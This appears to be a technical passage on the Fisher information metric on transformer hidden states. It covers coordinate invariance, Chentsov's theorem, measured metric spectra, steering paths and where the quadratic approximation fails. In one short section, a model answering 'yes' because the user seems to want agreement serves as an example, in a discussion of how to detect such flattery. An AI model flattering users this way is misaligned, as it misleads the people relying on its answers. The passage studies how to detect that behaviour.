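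*Predictive Geometry* fixes one target position and joins the hidden states at all positions up to and including it into one vector. The metric then has a diagonal block for each position. A change at an earlier position can reach the target only through attention in the layers above, and its total effect is the sum over all routes through layers and positions. If there is no route, the block is zero. For example, after the last layer, only the target position's own state affects the target prediction, so the blocks for all earlier positions are zero, even though those states determine the predictions at their own positions.

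Liu and colleagues carry the metric back to each token's input vector, which gives one matrix per token. The trace of that matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries) is proportional to the average KL divergence caused by a very small random step of fixed length in that token's vector.

*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* reduces the output to the tokens of one concept, such as the seven days of the week, plus a single class for everything else. Eight probabilities that sum to one can vary in only seven independent ways, so the metric has at most seven independent directions with nonzero length. The hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, so at least 4,089 independent directions have zero length. The paper uses damping to give these directions some length. Instead of computing the Jacobian, it trains a separate network whose distances approximate those between outputs.

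Merging tokens in the three-token model has the same effect. If the output shows only whether the next token is the first one, the bottom-right entry of $G$ falls from 0.04 to 0.023 and the other entries stay the same. This makes (1, 6) a null direction. A step of (0.1, 0.6) raises the second token from 20% to 22% and lowers the third by the same amount, but the first stays at 70%, so the merged output does not change.

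Wang and colleagues make roughly the opposite choice when they score interventions. Their off-target KL removes the concept's own tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, so moving probability from "run" to "runs" counts as no change. Their metric $G$ still covers the full vocabulary.

One could also measure the Euclidean distance between logits, which gives the metric $J^\top W^\top W J$, where the rows of $W$ are the unembedding vectors. Papers that define $J$ as the Jacobian of the logits write this metric as $J^\top J$. Unlike the Fisher metric, it assigns positive length to a change that adds the same number to every logit. Subtracting the average logit first removes this problem, and the metric then has the same exact null directions as $G$.

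Euclidean logit distance and the Fisher metric still differ greatly along the nearly null directions. Raising a token's logit by a small fixed amount covers the same Euclidean distance whether the token's probability is one in a million or one half, but the squared Fisher length is about 250,000 times smaller for the rarer token. Euclidean distance therefore gives changes to tokens that the model almost never produces as much weight as changes to likely ones.

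The table shows the squared lengths of three steps at the earlier layer of the three-token model, at the point where the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Step | Fisher, all three tokens | Fisher, first token or other | Euclidean distance on logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.0084 | 0.0084 | 0.0400 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 0.0025 |
| (0.1, 0.6) | 0.0060 | 0 | 0.1300 |

Of the three steps, the one that does not change the merged output is the longest in logit distance. A bound in *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* implies that the squared Fisher length is at most half the squared logit distance, but it can be an arbitrarily small fraction of that squared distance.

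The Hellinger distance, by contrast, gives the Fisher metric up to a constant factor. It compares the square roots of the probabilities, and for small steps its square, $\tfrac12\sum_y(\sqrt{p(y)}-\sqrt{q(y)})^2$, is about a quarter of the KL divergence. For the step (0.1, 0), the squared distance is 0.0010 and the KL divergence is 0.0041. *A Markov Categorical Framework* shows that the same holds, with other constants, for every sufficiently smooth measure in a large family called f-divergences. Using the Hellinger distance therefore changes only the scale of the metric in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, and the rest of its difference from $G$ comes from its short list of tokens. For large steps, the two measures are no longer proportional, because the Hellinger distance cannot exceed one and the KL divergence has no upper limit.

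### How far is the metric from Euclidean in real models?

Wang and colleagues computed $G$ exactly in GPT-2 Small, for 100 contexts at each of four layers. They looked for the multiple of the identity matrix, $cI$, that comes closest to $G$, and measured what remained as a share of the size of $G$:

$$\min_c \frac{\|G - cI\|_F}{\|G\|_F} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{d}\,\frac{(\sum_k \mu_k)^2}{\sum_k \mu_k^2}}$$

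The norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries, $d$ is the number of coordinates and the $\mu_k$ are the eigenvalues of $G$. The fraction under the root is the participation rank, one way to count the directions that carry most of the metric's weight. The share would be zero if all directions affected the output equally. The median share ranged from 97.8% to 99.6% across layers, which corresponds to about 6 to 34 of the 768 directions.

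They also report an effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the probability distribution formed by dividing the eigenvalues by their sum. It equals $d$ if all eigenvalues are equal and approaches one if a single eigenvalue dominates. Unlike the effective dimension, it uses no damping. In the three-token example, it falls from 1.43 for $H$ to 1.10 for $G$.

| Model | Layer | Median condition number | Median effective rank | Share of dimension |
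|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3 | 95 million | 18.2 | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | 6 | 71 million | 28.6 | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Small | 9 | 50 million | 116.5 | 15.2% |
| GPT-2 Small | 11 | 49 million | 131.0 | 17.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 12,000 | 4.25 | 0.10% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16 | 4,000 | 5.63 | 0.14% |
| Llama-3-8B | 24 | 3,900 | 4.45 | 0.11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 120,000 | 3.15 | 0.08% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 18,000 | 4.54 | 0.11% |
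| Qwen3-8B | 27 | 2,900 | 6.07 | 0.15% |

In GPT-2 Small the metric is more uneven at earlier layers on both measures. The effective rank also varies widely between contexts. At layer 9, it ranged from 39 to 152 across the middle half of contexts. The condition numbers deserve less weight, because they depend on the smallest eigenvalue and would be infinite if any direction were exactly null.

The figures for the two 8-billion-parameter models are not directly comparable with those for GPT-2. Computing $G$ exactly takes too much computation at that size, so Wang and colleagues approximated it within a subspace of 50 directions. This limited the effective rank to at most 50, or 1.2% of the dimension, whatever the true spectrum. The condition numbers also leave out directions outside the subspace, so they look much smaller than GPT-2's.

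Wang and colleagues infer that the 50 directions hold essentially all of the metric's weight, but the table supports this better for some layers than for others. At layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, the smallest retained eigenvalue is about 1/4,000 of the largest. Even if the method found the 50 largest eigenvalues, each of the other 4,046 could be nearly as large as the smallest retained one, and their sum could roughly equal the largest. At layer 6 of Qwen3-8B, the same calculation limits the sum of the omitted eigenvalues to about 3% of the largest.

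Other studies also find strong concentration. *Predictive Geometry* measured the participation rank of the version of $G$ that covers all positions in several models. The rank rises gradually with depth but stays far below the hidden dimension. The paper also found that, at almost every layer, steps along the leading eigenvectors produced orders of magnitude more KL divergence than steps of equal Euclidean length in the remaining directions.

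The studies agree less on which layers have the greatest contrast between strong and weak directions. *Predictive Geometry* found that the gap typically widened towards the last layers, whereas Picozzi found the metric most uneven at early to middle layers, and Wang and colleagues found that condition numbers rise towards the early layers. These results do not strictly contradict one another, because the studies use different measures and only *Predictive Geometry* includes changes at other positions.

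*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) offers evidence that does not involve $H$. It multiplied the layer Jacobians of Llama 3.1 8B and computed the effective rank from the squared singular values of the product, which measure how much the network stretches each direction. The effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for the full stack. For a 42-layer Gemma model, it was 5.9. Before training, an OLMo model had an effective rank of about 326 over its full depth, so the architecture alone does not explain values this low.

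An effective rank of 6.7 shows that a few of the 4,096 directions receive most of the stretching between the first layer and the last. The rest may still have some effect, so this result is weaker than the paper's conclusion that only about seven directions survive. $G$ also need not be concentrated in the same way as $J$. If the network strongly amplifies a direction that only lengthens the last state, the final normalisation removes most of that change before it reaches the logits.

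These figures show that the ordinary Euclidean metric is a poor match for $G$ in the coordinates in which each model stores its hidden states. They don't establish whether some other fixed matrix would fit well.

Bond, Özlü and colleagues (2026) apply the same construction to vision transformers in *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces*, using Euclidean distance on outputs such as depth maps and camera positions. Sensitivity was more concentrated for some outputs than for others. The 20 leading directions accounted for about 96% of the sensitivity of one depth estimator, but only 33% for an image embedding.

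## What does it mean that the metric does not depend on coordinates?

The length that $G$ gives to a particular change of the hidden state is the same in any coordinates. Rewriting the network in new coordinates changes both the entries of $G$ and the components of the displacement, but the two changes cancel when the length is computed.

### The transformation rule

Suppose a network stores $h' = Ah$ in place of $h$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix, and the rest of the network compensates. The function from the stored state to the final representation becomes $f(A^{-1}h')$, and by the chain rule its Jacobian is $JA^{-1}$. The predictions are the same as before, so $H$ is too. The new metric is therefore

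$$G' = (JA^{-1})^\top H\,(JA^{-1}) = A^{-\top} G A^{-1}$$

The network now stores a displacement $v$ as $Av$, which has the squared length

$$(Av)^\top A^{-\top} G A^{-1} (Av) = v^\top G v$$

For a smooth nonlinear change of coordinates, the same rule holds for small displacements, with $A$ as the matrix of first derivatives at $h$.

Replacing the identity matrix with $A^{-\top}A^{-1}$ after the rewriting would also preserve Euclidean lengths. But someone who receives only the rewritten network doesn't know $A$. They can still compute $G'$ from the network itself and get the same lengths as before, whereas Euclidean lengths measured in the new coordinates differ from the original ones.

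### What changes and what does not

Take the earlier layer of the three-token model, where the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and store half the first coordinate and twice the second. The metric changes as follows:

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.84 & -0.14 \\ -0.14 & 0.04 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G' = \begin{pmatrix} 3.36 & -0.14 \\ -0.14 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}$$

The table compares quantities computed from these matrices. The last two rows give steps that, to first order, raise the log-odds of the first token by 0.1. Both columns give these steps in the original coordinates.

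| Quantity | Computed from $G$ | Computed from $G'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length of (0.1, 0) | 0.0084 | 0.0084 |
| Rank | 2 | 2 |
| Eigenvalues | 0.864 and 0.016 | 3.366 and 0.004 |
| Condition number | 53 | 809 |
| Effective rank | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Natural-gradient step, undamped | (0.050, 0) | (0.050, 0) |
| Same step, damped with 0.1 times the identity | (0.049, −0.007) | (0.050, −0.0005) |

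The eigenvalues of the metric $G$ depend on the coordinates because the coordinates determine which steps have unit length. If $G$ is invertible at a hidden state $h$, changing coordinates to $h' = Ah$ with $A = G^{1/2}$ turns $G$ into the identity matrix at that state. The condition number is then 1 and the effective rank equals the full dimension. The same $A$ cannot do this at two states whose metrics differ.

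The condition numbers and effective ranks that Wang and colleagues measured in GPT-2 Small therefore describe the model in the coordinates that training produced. They matter in practice because researchers usually add steering vectors in those coordinates, but another network with identical behaviour could have quite different values.

Comparing the metrics at two hidden states gives numbers that no linear change of coordinates affects. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the two metrics and $G_1$ is invertible, these numbers are the eigenvalues of $G_1^{-1}G_2$. The smallest and largest eigenvalues are the minimum and maximum ratios of a step's squared length at the second state to its squared length at the first.

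Distances between predicted distributions stay the same too, because the rewriting leaves every prediction unchanged.

### Natural-gradient steps and damping

For an objective with gradient $q$, the natural-gradient step is proportional to $G^{-1}q$. The gradient becomes $A^{-\top}q$ in the new coordinates, so the new step is

$$(G')^{-1}A^{-\top}q = A\,G^{-1}q$$

This is the original step written in the new coordinates. In the toy model, it raises the first token's logit and leaves the ratio between the other two tokens' probabilities unchanged.

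If $G$ has null directions, it has no inverse. There is still a shortest step under $G$ that produces a given first-order change in the objective, as long as the objective depends only on the output that $G$ measures. This step is not unique, because adding a null direction to it does not change its length under $G$. The Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, the usual substitute for the inverse, picks the one with the smallest Euclidean length, and this choice depends on coordinates.

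For example, merging the second and third tokens makes (1, 6) a null direction. For the same rise of 0.1 in log-odds, the pseudoinverse gives the step (0.0486, −0.0081) in the original coordinates and a step equivalent to (0.0499, −0.0005) in the rewritten ones. To first order, both steps have the same effect on the first token, but they divide the remaining probability differently between the other two. Picozzi treats all such steps as a single solution, defined only up to null directions.

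Damping removes the ambiguity by replacing $G$ with $G + \alpha R$, where $R$ is a positive-definite matrix. The resulting step does not depend on coordinates only if $R$ transforms as $G$ does, to $A^{-\top}RA^{-1}$. Setting $R$ to the identity matrix in the new coordinates is the same as using $A^\top A$ in the original ones.

Picozzi tested the difference at the final representation of Pythia-410M, using 12 prompts and a damping of 1% of the metric's largest eigenvalue. He changed the representation's coordinates using matrices with condition numbers from 1 to 100. Transforming the damping matrix to match the new coordinates reproduced the original direction with a relative error of at most $7.4 \times 10^{-13}$. Using a new identity matrix for damping instead gave a median relative error of 1.23 and a minimum of 0.54, excluding the cases with a condition number of 1. A relative error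 of 1 means the discrepancy is as large as the original vector.

The tiny error mainly confirms that the code is correct, since the algebra guarantees the result. The large error shows that the damping matrix can substantially affect the answer, even when the new coordinates stretch some directions only three times as much as others. The exact size of the large error depends on the matrices chosen for the test, which covered only one model and one layer.

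Transforming the identity matrix along with the coordinates makes the results consistent, but they still depend on the coordinates in which someone first chose the identity. One can instead compute $R$ from data, for instance as the inverse covariance of hidden states or the average of $G$ over a set of prompts. Both transform correctly under linear changes of coordinates, but they depend on the choice of data.

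Losing invariance does not always harm performance. Ollivier trained small networks with sigmoid and tanh activation functions, which differ only by shift and scale. Adding a multiple of the identity to the metric made equivalent networks follow different paths after about a dozen iterations, but their overall performance was the same. Keeping only the diagonal of the metric had a larger effect. On a task of reproducing 100-bit strings, the final loss was about 12 bits per sample with sigmoid and 3.5 with tanh.

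### What Chentsov's theorem adds

Pulling back any inner product on outputs, such as the Euclidean inner product on logits, gives a matrix that follows the same transformation rule as the Fisher metric. The rule alone therefore does not single out the Fisher metric. Chentsov's theorem does so by adding a requirement about the outcomes themselves.

Suppose that whenever a model predicts "cat", a fair coin decides whether to print "cat" or "Cat". The coin toss reveals nothing about the model, so splitting the outcome in two should not change the distance between predictions. If $u_a$ is a small change in the probability of outcome $a$, the squared Fisher length is

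$$\sum_a \frac{u_a^2}{p_a}$$

Splitting an outcome in half replaces its term $u^2/p$ with $2 \times (u/2)^2/(p/2)$, which is the same number. Euclidean distance between probabilities changes under the same split, because its term $u^2$ becomes $u^2/2$.

Chentsov's theorem concerns distributions over any finite number of outcomes, two or more, that give each outcome a positive probability. If a metric on these distributions varies continuously with the probabilities and stays the same whenever outcomes are relabelled or split with fixed odds, it must be the Fisher metric, up to one constant factor. *The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric* (2013) points out that Chentsov required positive probabilities because the metric's formula divides by them. Softmax predictions meet this condition.

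The proof starts from the uniform distribution. If six outcomes each have probability 1/6, relabelling them cannot change a length, so the squared length must be a constant times the sum of the squared changes. We can split the outcomes of the distribution (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) into six equally likely ones, so its metric follows from the uniform case. The same argument covers all distributions with rational probabilities, and continuity extends it to the rest.

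*Information geometry and sufficient statistics* (2012) derives the same metric by requiring that processing the outcomes, such as merging them or adding noise, never lengthens a step. In the toy model, merging the last two tokens shortened the step (0.1, 0.6) to zero and left the length of (0.1, 0) unchanged.

*Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (2017) argues that requiring invariance under every sufficient statistic (a summary of the data that loses no information about the parameters) may be too strong for an exponential family, and that it is more natural to use only the family's own canonical statistics. For a softmax with fixed unembedding vectors, these are the entries of $w_y$. The classical theorem thus applies most directly to the space of all token distributions, from which the model's metric is pulled back.

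Measuring the next token, a whole continuation or a short list of weekdays gives a different $G$ in each case. All of these matrices follow the transformation rule, so the theorem does not determine which output to measure.

The metric also doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. Moving 1% of probability from "cat" to "kitten" has the same length as moving it from "cat" to "treaty" if "kitten" and "treaty" are equally likely. Picozzi notes that describing movement between separate sets of tokens also requires a distance between the tokens. Counting synonyms as close would mean giving up part of the invariance that the theorem assumes.

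### Comparing models by their predictions

Since distances between predictions do not depend on hidden coordinates, they can be compared across models with different architectures. Picozzi ran ten models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on the same 200 sentence openings from Wikipedia. For each model, he calculated the Fisher–Rao distance between its predictions for every pair of openings:

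$$d_{ij} = 2\arccos \sum_a \sqrt{p_i(a)\,p_j(a)}$$

Here $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the model's predictions for openings $i$ and $j$. The distance is the length of the shortest path between them through the space of all distributions. It ranges from zero, for identical predictions, to $\pi$, for predictions with no outcomes in common.

He then measured how similarly two models rank the pairs of openings from nearest to farthest. Across 29 pairs of models from different families and with different tokenizers, the mean rank correlation was 0.88 for distances between predictions and 0.62 for cosine distances between hidden states at a middle layer. The correlation was higher for predictions in every pair of models. At least 98% of the prediction-based correlation remained after controlling for similarity in spelling or for the predictions of a model based on counts of short word sequences.

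This result depends little on the choice of Fisher–Rao distance. Mean agreement was 0.952 with Fisher–Rao, 0.947 with Jensen–Shannon divergence, 0.935 with total variation and 0.892 with Euclidean distance between probabilities. Picozzi bases his choice of Fisher–Rao on Chentsov's theorem rather than on these scores.

Agreement between the cosine distances of hidden states depends on coordinates. When Picozzi multiplied the hidden states by random invertible matrices, this agreement fell by up to 28%, while agreement between predictions did not change. He also constructed two sets of hidden states that give identical outputs but whose cosine distances have a rank correlation of −4/17. Low agreement between hidden states therefore doesn't show that two models work differently.

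Two models can agree closely in their predictions and still work differently. The comparison uses only the final probabilities, not $J$ or $G$, so a lookup table with the same probabilities as a transformer would agree with it perfectly. Models that predict the same language accurately must also have similar distances between predictions. For models that share a vocabulary, Picozzi proves that the mean squared difference between their distances is at most $4(\varepsilon_A + \varepsilon_B)$, where $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$ are the models' average KL divergences from the true distribution. Distance here is the Euclidean distance between square-root probabilities, $\|\sqrt p - \sqrt q\|$.

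An experiment with synthetic languages supports this explanation. Picozzi trained a transformer and two kinds of recurrent network on eight pairs of languages with known probabilities. Changing the language reproduced more than 99% of the true difference in squared distance. Changing the architecture had almost no effect, so the networks learned nearly the same output geometry despite their different internal operations.

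Two models can also have similar rankings but make different predictions. In ten pairs of models with a shared tokenizer, the median square-root distance between the two models' predictions for the same opening ranged from 0.30 to 0.71. The largest possible distance is about 1.41.

*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) also compares models by their behaviour, using their predictions more directly. It describes each model by the log-probabilities the model assigns to a collection of texts, and constructs coordinates in which the squared Euclidean distance between two models approximates their KL divergence.

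### States that predict alike for different reasons

An output-based metric can miss differences that matter for interpretation. Suppose a user asks a model whether a claim is true. The model may answer "yes" because the claim is correct or because the user seems to want agreement. If the hidden states in these two cases give the same next-token probabilities, the distance between their predictions is zero. $G$ also gives zero length to any small step that changes the reason without changing those probabilities.

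Exact matches may be rare. Picozzi cites research showing that, under mild conditions, different inputs almost always produce different hidden states, and that much of a prompt can be reconstructed from the next-token distribution alone. But recoverable information can still have only a tiny effect on the probabilities, and its length under the metric is then tiny too.

Measuring more outputs is a better remedy. If the user objects in the next message, a model that was flattering them may change its answer, while one that was relying on the facts may keep it. A metric that includes these later replies would separate the two states, but it would still miss any reason that does not affect the measured outputs.

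Euclidean distance would usually separate the states too, but it does not show whether the difference matters. A probe is more useful here. It needs no metric, so a probe for flattery could respond to a step with zero length under $G$. Researchers would still have to show that it tracks flattery.

Picozzi acknowledges that the metric measures a feature's effect on the output, not what the feature represents. The objection therefore counts against using $G$ alone to decide whether two states have the same meaning. It is much weaker when the aim is to measure how much an intervention changes a chosen set of predictions.

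## What happens over larger distances?

Steering often moves a hidden state much further than the small steps for which $\tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta$ approximates the KL divergence. Over such distances, both the prediction and the response of the remaining layers change, so the metric at the starting point may give a poor estimate of the whole step's effect.

### Where the quadratic approximation fails

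At the final layer of the three-token model, the starting probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The table gives the divergence in nats as the hidden state moves along the first axis.

| Step along the first axis | Quadratic estimate | With cubic term | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| −0.5 | 0.026 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| +2 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| −2 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| +10 | 10.5 | −3.5 | 2.6 |
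| −10 | 10.5 | 24.5 | 5.8 |

The quadratic formula gives a step and its reverse the same divergence, but the true values differ because the metric changes along the way. Raising the first token's logit by 2 takes its probability from 70% to 95%, and the top-left entry of $H$ falls from 0.21 to 0.05. Lowering the logit by 2 takes the probability down to 24%, and on the way it passes through 50%, where that entry peaks at 0.25. The exact divergence is a weighted average of the metric along the straight line:

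$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 (1-t)\;\delta^\top H(\lambda + t\delta)\,\delta\; dt$$

If $H$ were constant, this would equal the quadratic estimate. The weight $1-t$ makes the metric near the start count most.

The first correction is a cubic term, one sixth of the third central moment of the logit changes:

$$\tfrac16 \sum_y p(y)\,\big(\delta^\top (w_y - \bar w)\big)^3$$

The second-order term depends on how spread out the logit changes are, and the cubic term depends on how skewed they are. For the step of +2, the logit change is 2 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. The mean is 1.4, so the deviations from it are 0.6 and −1.4. Because the larger deviation is negative, the cubic term is also negative, at −0.11. For the opposite step it is +0.11.

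This correction helps at a distance of 0.5, but at 10 it produces a negative divergence, which is impossible. The true divergence eventually grows linearly with the step. Once the first token has nearly all the probability, each further unit adds 0.3 nats, because the other tokens started with 30% of the probability.

At earlier layers the cubic term has a second part, which comes from the curvature of the network. If $c$ is the second derivative of $f$ along $\delta$, the final representation moves by about $J\delta + \tfrac12 c$, which adds $\tfrac12 (J\delta)^\top H c$ to the cubic term. The two parts may reinforce or cancel each other. For example, at the same starting point, they cancel almost exactly if the layers in between turn a step of $x$ into a change of $2x + 0.27x^2$ in the first coordinate of $\lambda$. Picozzi computes both parts by automatic differentiation and checks their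 sum against finite differences. The softmax part is the whole correction only if the map from hidden state to logits is linear apart from a constant shift.

Picozzi found a close match between measured and predicted divergence for small steps. In another experiment, he tested three intervention sizes in 11 models. He used the metric alone to predict how many times more output divergence a Euclidean step would cause than a damped natural-gradient step with the same effect on the objective, then measured this advantage. The ratio of measured to predicted advantage averaged 0.918 at the smallest size, 0.860 at the next and 0.755 at the largest, and it fell in every model. At the largest size, a predicted tenfold advantage would typically shrink to about 7.6-fold. Each advantage is a ratio of two divergences, so these averages do not show which one the quadratic formula misjudged.

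### How far can a step safely go?

Wang and colleagues derive a critical radius within which the quadratic formula is reliable. Let $m$ be the smallest eigenvalue of $G$ in the subspace that contains the step. The quadratic term for a step of length $r$ is then at least $\tfrac12 m r^2$. Suppose that the formula's error is at most $C r^3$ for all steps up to some length $r_0$. The error stays below a chosen fraction $\eta$ of the quadratic term if

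$$r \le \min\left\{ r_0,\; \frac{\eta\, m}{2C} \right\}$$

Along the first axis of the three-token model, $m = 0.21$ and $C = 0.016$ for steps of any length. If we allow a 10% error, the radius is 0.65. The bound is fairly tight here, since a step of +0.65 produces 9% less divergence than the quadratic formula predicts.

A nearly null direction in a subspace can make the radius far too cautious, because it shrinks the radius for all steps, including those along directions where the formula works well. In the example, the smaller eigenvalue of $H$ is 0.043, so a bound that covers every direction in the plane allows a step of only 0.13, even with the same $C$.

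The metric may also give a good steering direction when its divergence estimate is inaccurate. Wang and colleagues tested this in synthetic softmax models of three sizes, with 300 cases per size. The models were small enough to find the step with the least KL divergence exactly. The steps exceeded the critical radius by median factors of 82 to 1,183, yet the median cosine similarity between the metric's direction and the best direction was between 0.997 and 1.000. Finding a direction requires only the relative divergences of different steps, so an error that affects all of them similarly has little effect on the choice.

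The result does not show that one solve is enough for a large intervention in a real transformer, where the Jacobian may change more abruptly. Wang and colleagues make large concept changes in many steps, updating the metric between steps.

### Plateaus

The quadratic formula overestimates the divergence for the longest steps in the table above. It can also badly underestimate the divergence when a state lies on a plateau (a region where predictions hardly change) that borders a region where they change quickly.

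The "cat" and "dog" model has such a plateau. Moving from (5, 0) to (2, 0) raises the probability of "dog" from 0.005% to only 1.8%, but moving from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) raises it from 12% to 88%. The first segment is three tenths of the straight line from (5, 0) to (−5, 0) and contains 8% of the line's length under the metric. The second is one fifth of the line and contains 56%.

At (5, 0), the quadratic formula predicts a divergence of 0.009 nats for the move to (−5, 0). The exact divergence is 10 nats, about 1,100 times as large. Damping the metric at (5, 0) or computing it more carefully would not reveal this error, because it comes from how the metric changes along the line.

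A softmax can produce a plateau whenever a prediction is confident. At the confident point of the three-token model, for example, the quadratic formula gives 0.12 nats for the step of (0, 5), but the exact value is 0.86. The softmax inside an attention layer has the same shape, so a small change in an attention score may have little effect while a larger one redirects attention to another position.

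A small eigenvalue of $G$ therefore means only that a direction has little effect near the current hidden state. At an earlier layer, even an exact null direction of $G$ may affect the prediction farther along the line, because the Jacobian may be different there. Checking whether a direction is inactive over an intervention's full range requires running the model at several distances.

### Shortest paths

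One way to handle a varying metric is to divide a long move into short pieces. The length of a path $h(t)$ from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$ is

$$L = \int_0^1 \sqrt{\dot h(t)^\top\, G(h(t))\, \dot h(t)}\; dt$$

where $\dot h$ is the velocity along the path. A geodesic, in the sense used here, is the path of least length between two states. When $G$ is the same everywhere, straight lines are geodesics. When $G$ varies, a geodesic may bend to avoid places where movement changes the prediction a lot.

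The length of a path under $G$ equals the length of the route that the model's predictions take through the space of distributions. This length is at least the Fisher–Rao distance between the predictions at the two ends, and equals it only if the model can produce every distribution on the shortest route. The three-token model can, because its two coordinates are enough to produce any distribution over three tokens. A language model with 4,096 coordinates and over 100,000 tokens can't produce most distributions, so its shortest available route is usually longer than the Fisher–Rao distance.

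Null directions make geodesics ambiguous, because a path can move along them without getting longer. Damping resolves this ambiguity by favouring paths whose detours are short in Euclidean distance.

Length is also easy to confuse with the total KL divergence along a path. If a path of length $L$ is divided into $n$ equal short steps, the divergences of the steps add up to about $L^2/(2n)$. Doubling the number of steps along the same path halves this total, so totals are comparable only when the step sizes are similar.

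### Mixing logits and mixing distributions

At the final layer there are two natural straight lines between predictions, each straight only in its own coordinates. Park and colleagues call the straight line between two final representations $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$ the primal interpolation, and the straight line between their dual coordinates the dual interpolation. Information geometry calls both geodesics, but neither is in general a shortest path under $H$.

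Primal interpolation averages the logits, so each token's probability at the point $t$ is proportional to $p_0(y)^{1-t}\,p_1(y)^t$. A token that is very unlikely at either end stays fairly unlikely in the middle, while tokens that are plausible at both ends gain probability.

Dual interpolation averages the expected unembedding vectors. Park and colleagues describe the result as a linear mixture of the two distributions, $(1-t)\,p_0 + t\,p_1$. This description is exact if the model can produce the mixture. Otherwise, dual interpolation gives the distribution $q$ that minimizes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{mixture} \,\|\, q)$ among those the model can produce.

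Park and colleagues interpolate between a context that favours "Paris" and one that favours "Berlin". Near the middle of the primal path, both cities become less likely, and tokens such as "the" and "called" become more likely. On the dual path, both cities stay likely. They find the same pattern in CLIP with the captions "a black dog" and "a white dog". The middle of the primal path favours a picture of a black-and-white dog, whereas the dual path still favours pictures that match either caption.

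With only three tokens, we can calculate the difference exactly. Suppose one context gives "Paris" 89.9%, "Berlin" 0.1% and "the" 10%, and the other swaps the two cities' probabilities. The table compares the midpoints and lengths of three paths between these predictions.

| Path | "Paris" | "Berlin" | "the" | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing logits | 18.7% | 18.7% | 62.5% | 3.43 |
| Mixing distributions | 45.0% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 2.85 |
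| Shortest path | 41.4% | 41.4% | 17.2% | 2.82 |

Both contexts give "the" a probability of only 10%, yet mixing their logits makes it the most likely token. The shortest path is much closer to the one produced by mixing their distributions.

Park and colleagues explain the two behaviours by the direction of the KL divergence. The primal point minimises a weighted sum of divergences from itself to the two endpoints, and this sum is large if a token has substantial probability at the point but almost none at one endpoint. The dual point minimises the divergences from the endpoints to itself, which are large if a token is likely at either endpoint but has very low probability at the point. They compare the primal point to a logical AND and the dual point to a logical OR.

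The overlap is useful when the two contexts express conditions that should both hold, while the mixture is useful when they are alternative answers, because it keeps both. Adding a fixed vector to the final representation moves along a primal line, so at intermediate strengths it may unintentionally promote neutral tokens.

### Following the hidden states the model actually uses

A path can also go wrong by passing through hidden states that the model never produces on its own. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four arithmetic tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts asked for a day of the week, a month, a letter or an age, as in "What is four months after January?" Days and months form a cycle, while letters and ages form a line.

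They recorded hidden states at layer 28 and kept the 64 directions in which the states varied most. They averaged the states over all prompts with the same correct answer to get one centroid per answer, then fitted a smooth cubic spline through the centroids in order. They fitted a second curve to the model's average predictions, using the square roots of the probabilities of the answer tokens and of a single class for all other tokens. Taking square roots makes the Euclidean distance between two predictions equal to their Hellinger distance, up to a constant factor.

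To move the model from one answer to another, they replaced its hidden state with 50 successive points between two centroids. They did this for two paths, one along the fitted curve and one along a straight line, and averaged the resulting predictions over 16 prompts.

Along the curve, probability moved through neighbouring answers in order, for example from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. On straight lines it jumped between answers that are not neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight lines, unrelated tokens had more probability than any single answer. This resembles the rise of "the" in the example above, although here the network's last layers also process the altered state.

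Wurgaft and colleagues scored each path with an energy that is lower when the path's predictions stay closer to the curve of average predictions. They also ran the test in reverse, choosing a route along the prediction curve and searching for hidden states that would produce it. An $R^2$ score measures how closely the states they found follow the curve fitted to the hidden states, with 1 for a perfect match.

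| Task | Energy, curved path | Energy, straight line | $R^2$, reverse search | $R^2$, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

On average, the straight paths had about 2.8 times as much energy as the curved ones. This shows that a straight line between centroids can lead to predictions the model would not normally make on these tasks. However, the comparison concerns only the middle of the paths, since both kinds start and end at the same centroids. It also involves replacing the whole hidden state, whereas ordinary steering adds a vector to the state the prompt produced.

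The energy score rewards predictions that resemble the model's usual ones, whether or not they are coherent. An even split between Monday and Thursday is sensible for someone who is unsure which day is right. But under the measure used in the score, it is 0.35 away from a fully confident prediction of either day, because the model rarely makes such a split on these tasks.

The predictions also constrain the reverse search less than one might infer from the $R^2$ values, because many different hidden states produce the same eight probabilities in the weekday task. Wurgaft and colleagues searched only within the first 32 of the 64 directions used to fit the curve, which excludes most of the alternatives. The search therefore shows that suitable states exist near the curve, but the predictions alone do not determine those states.

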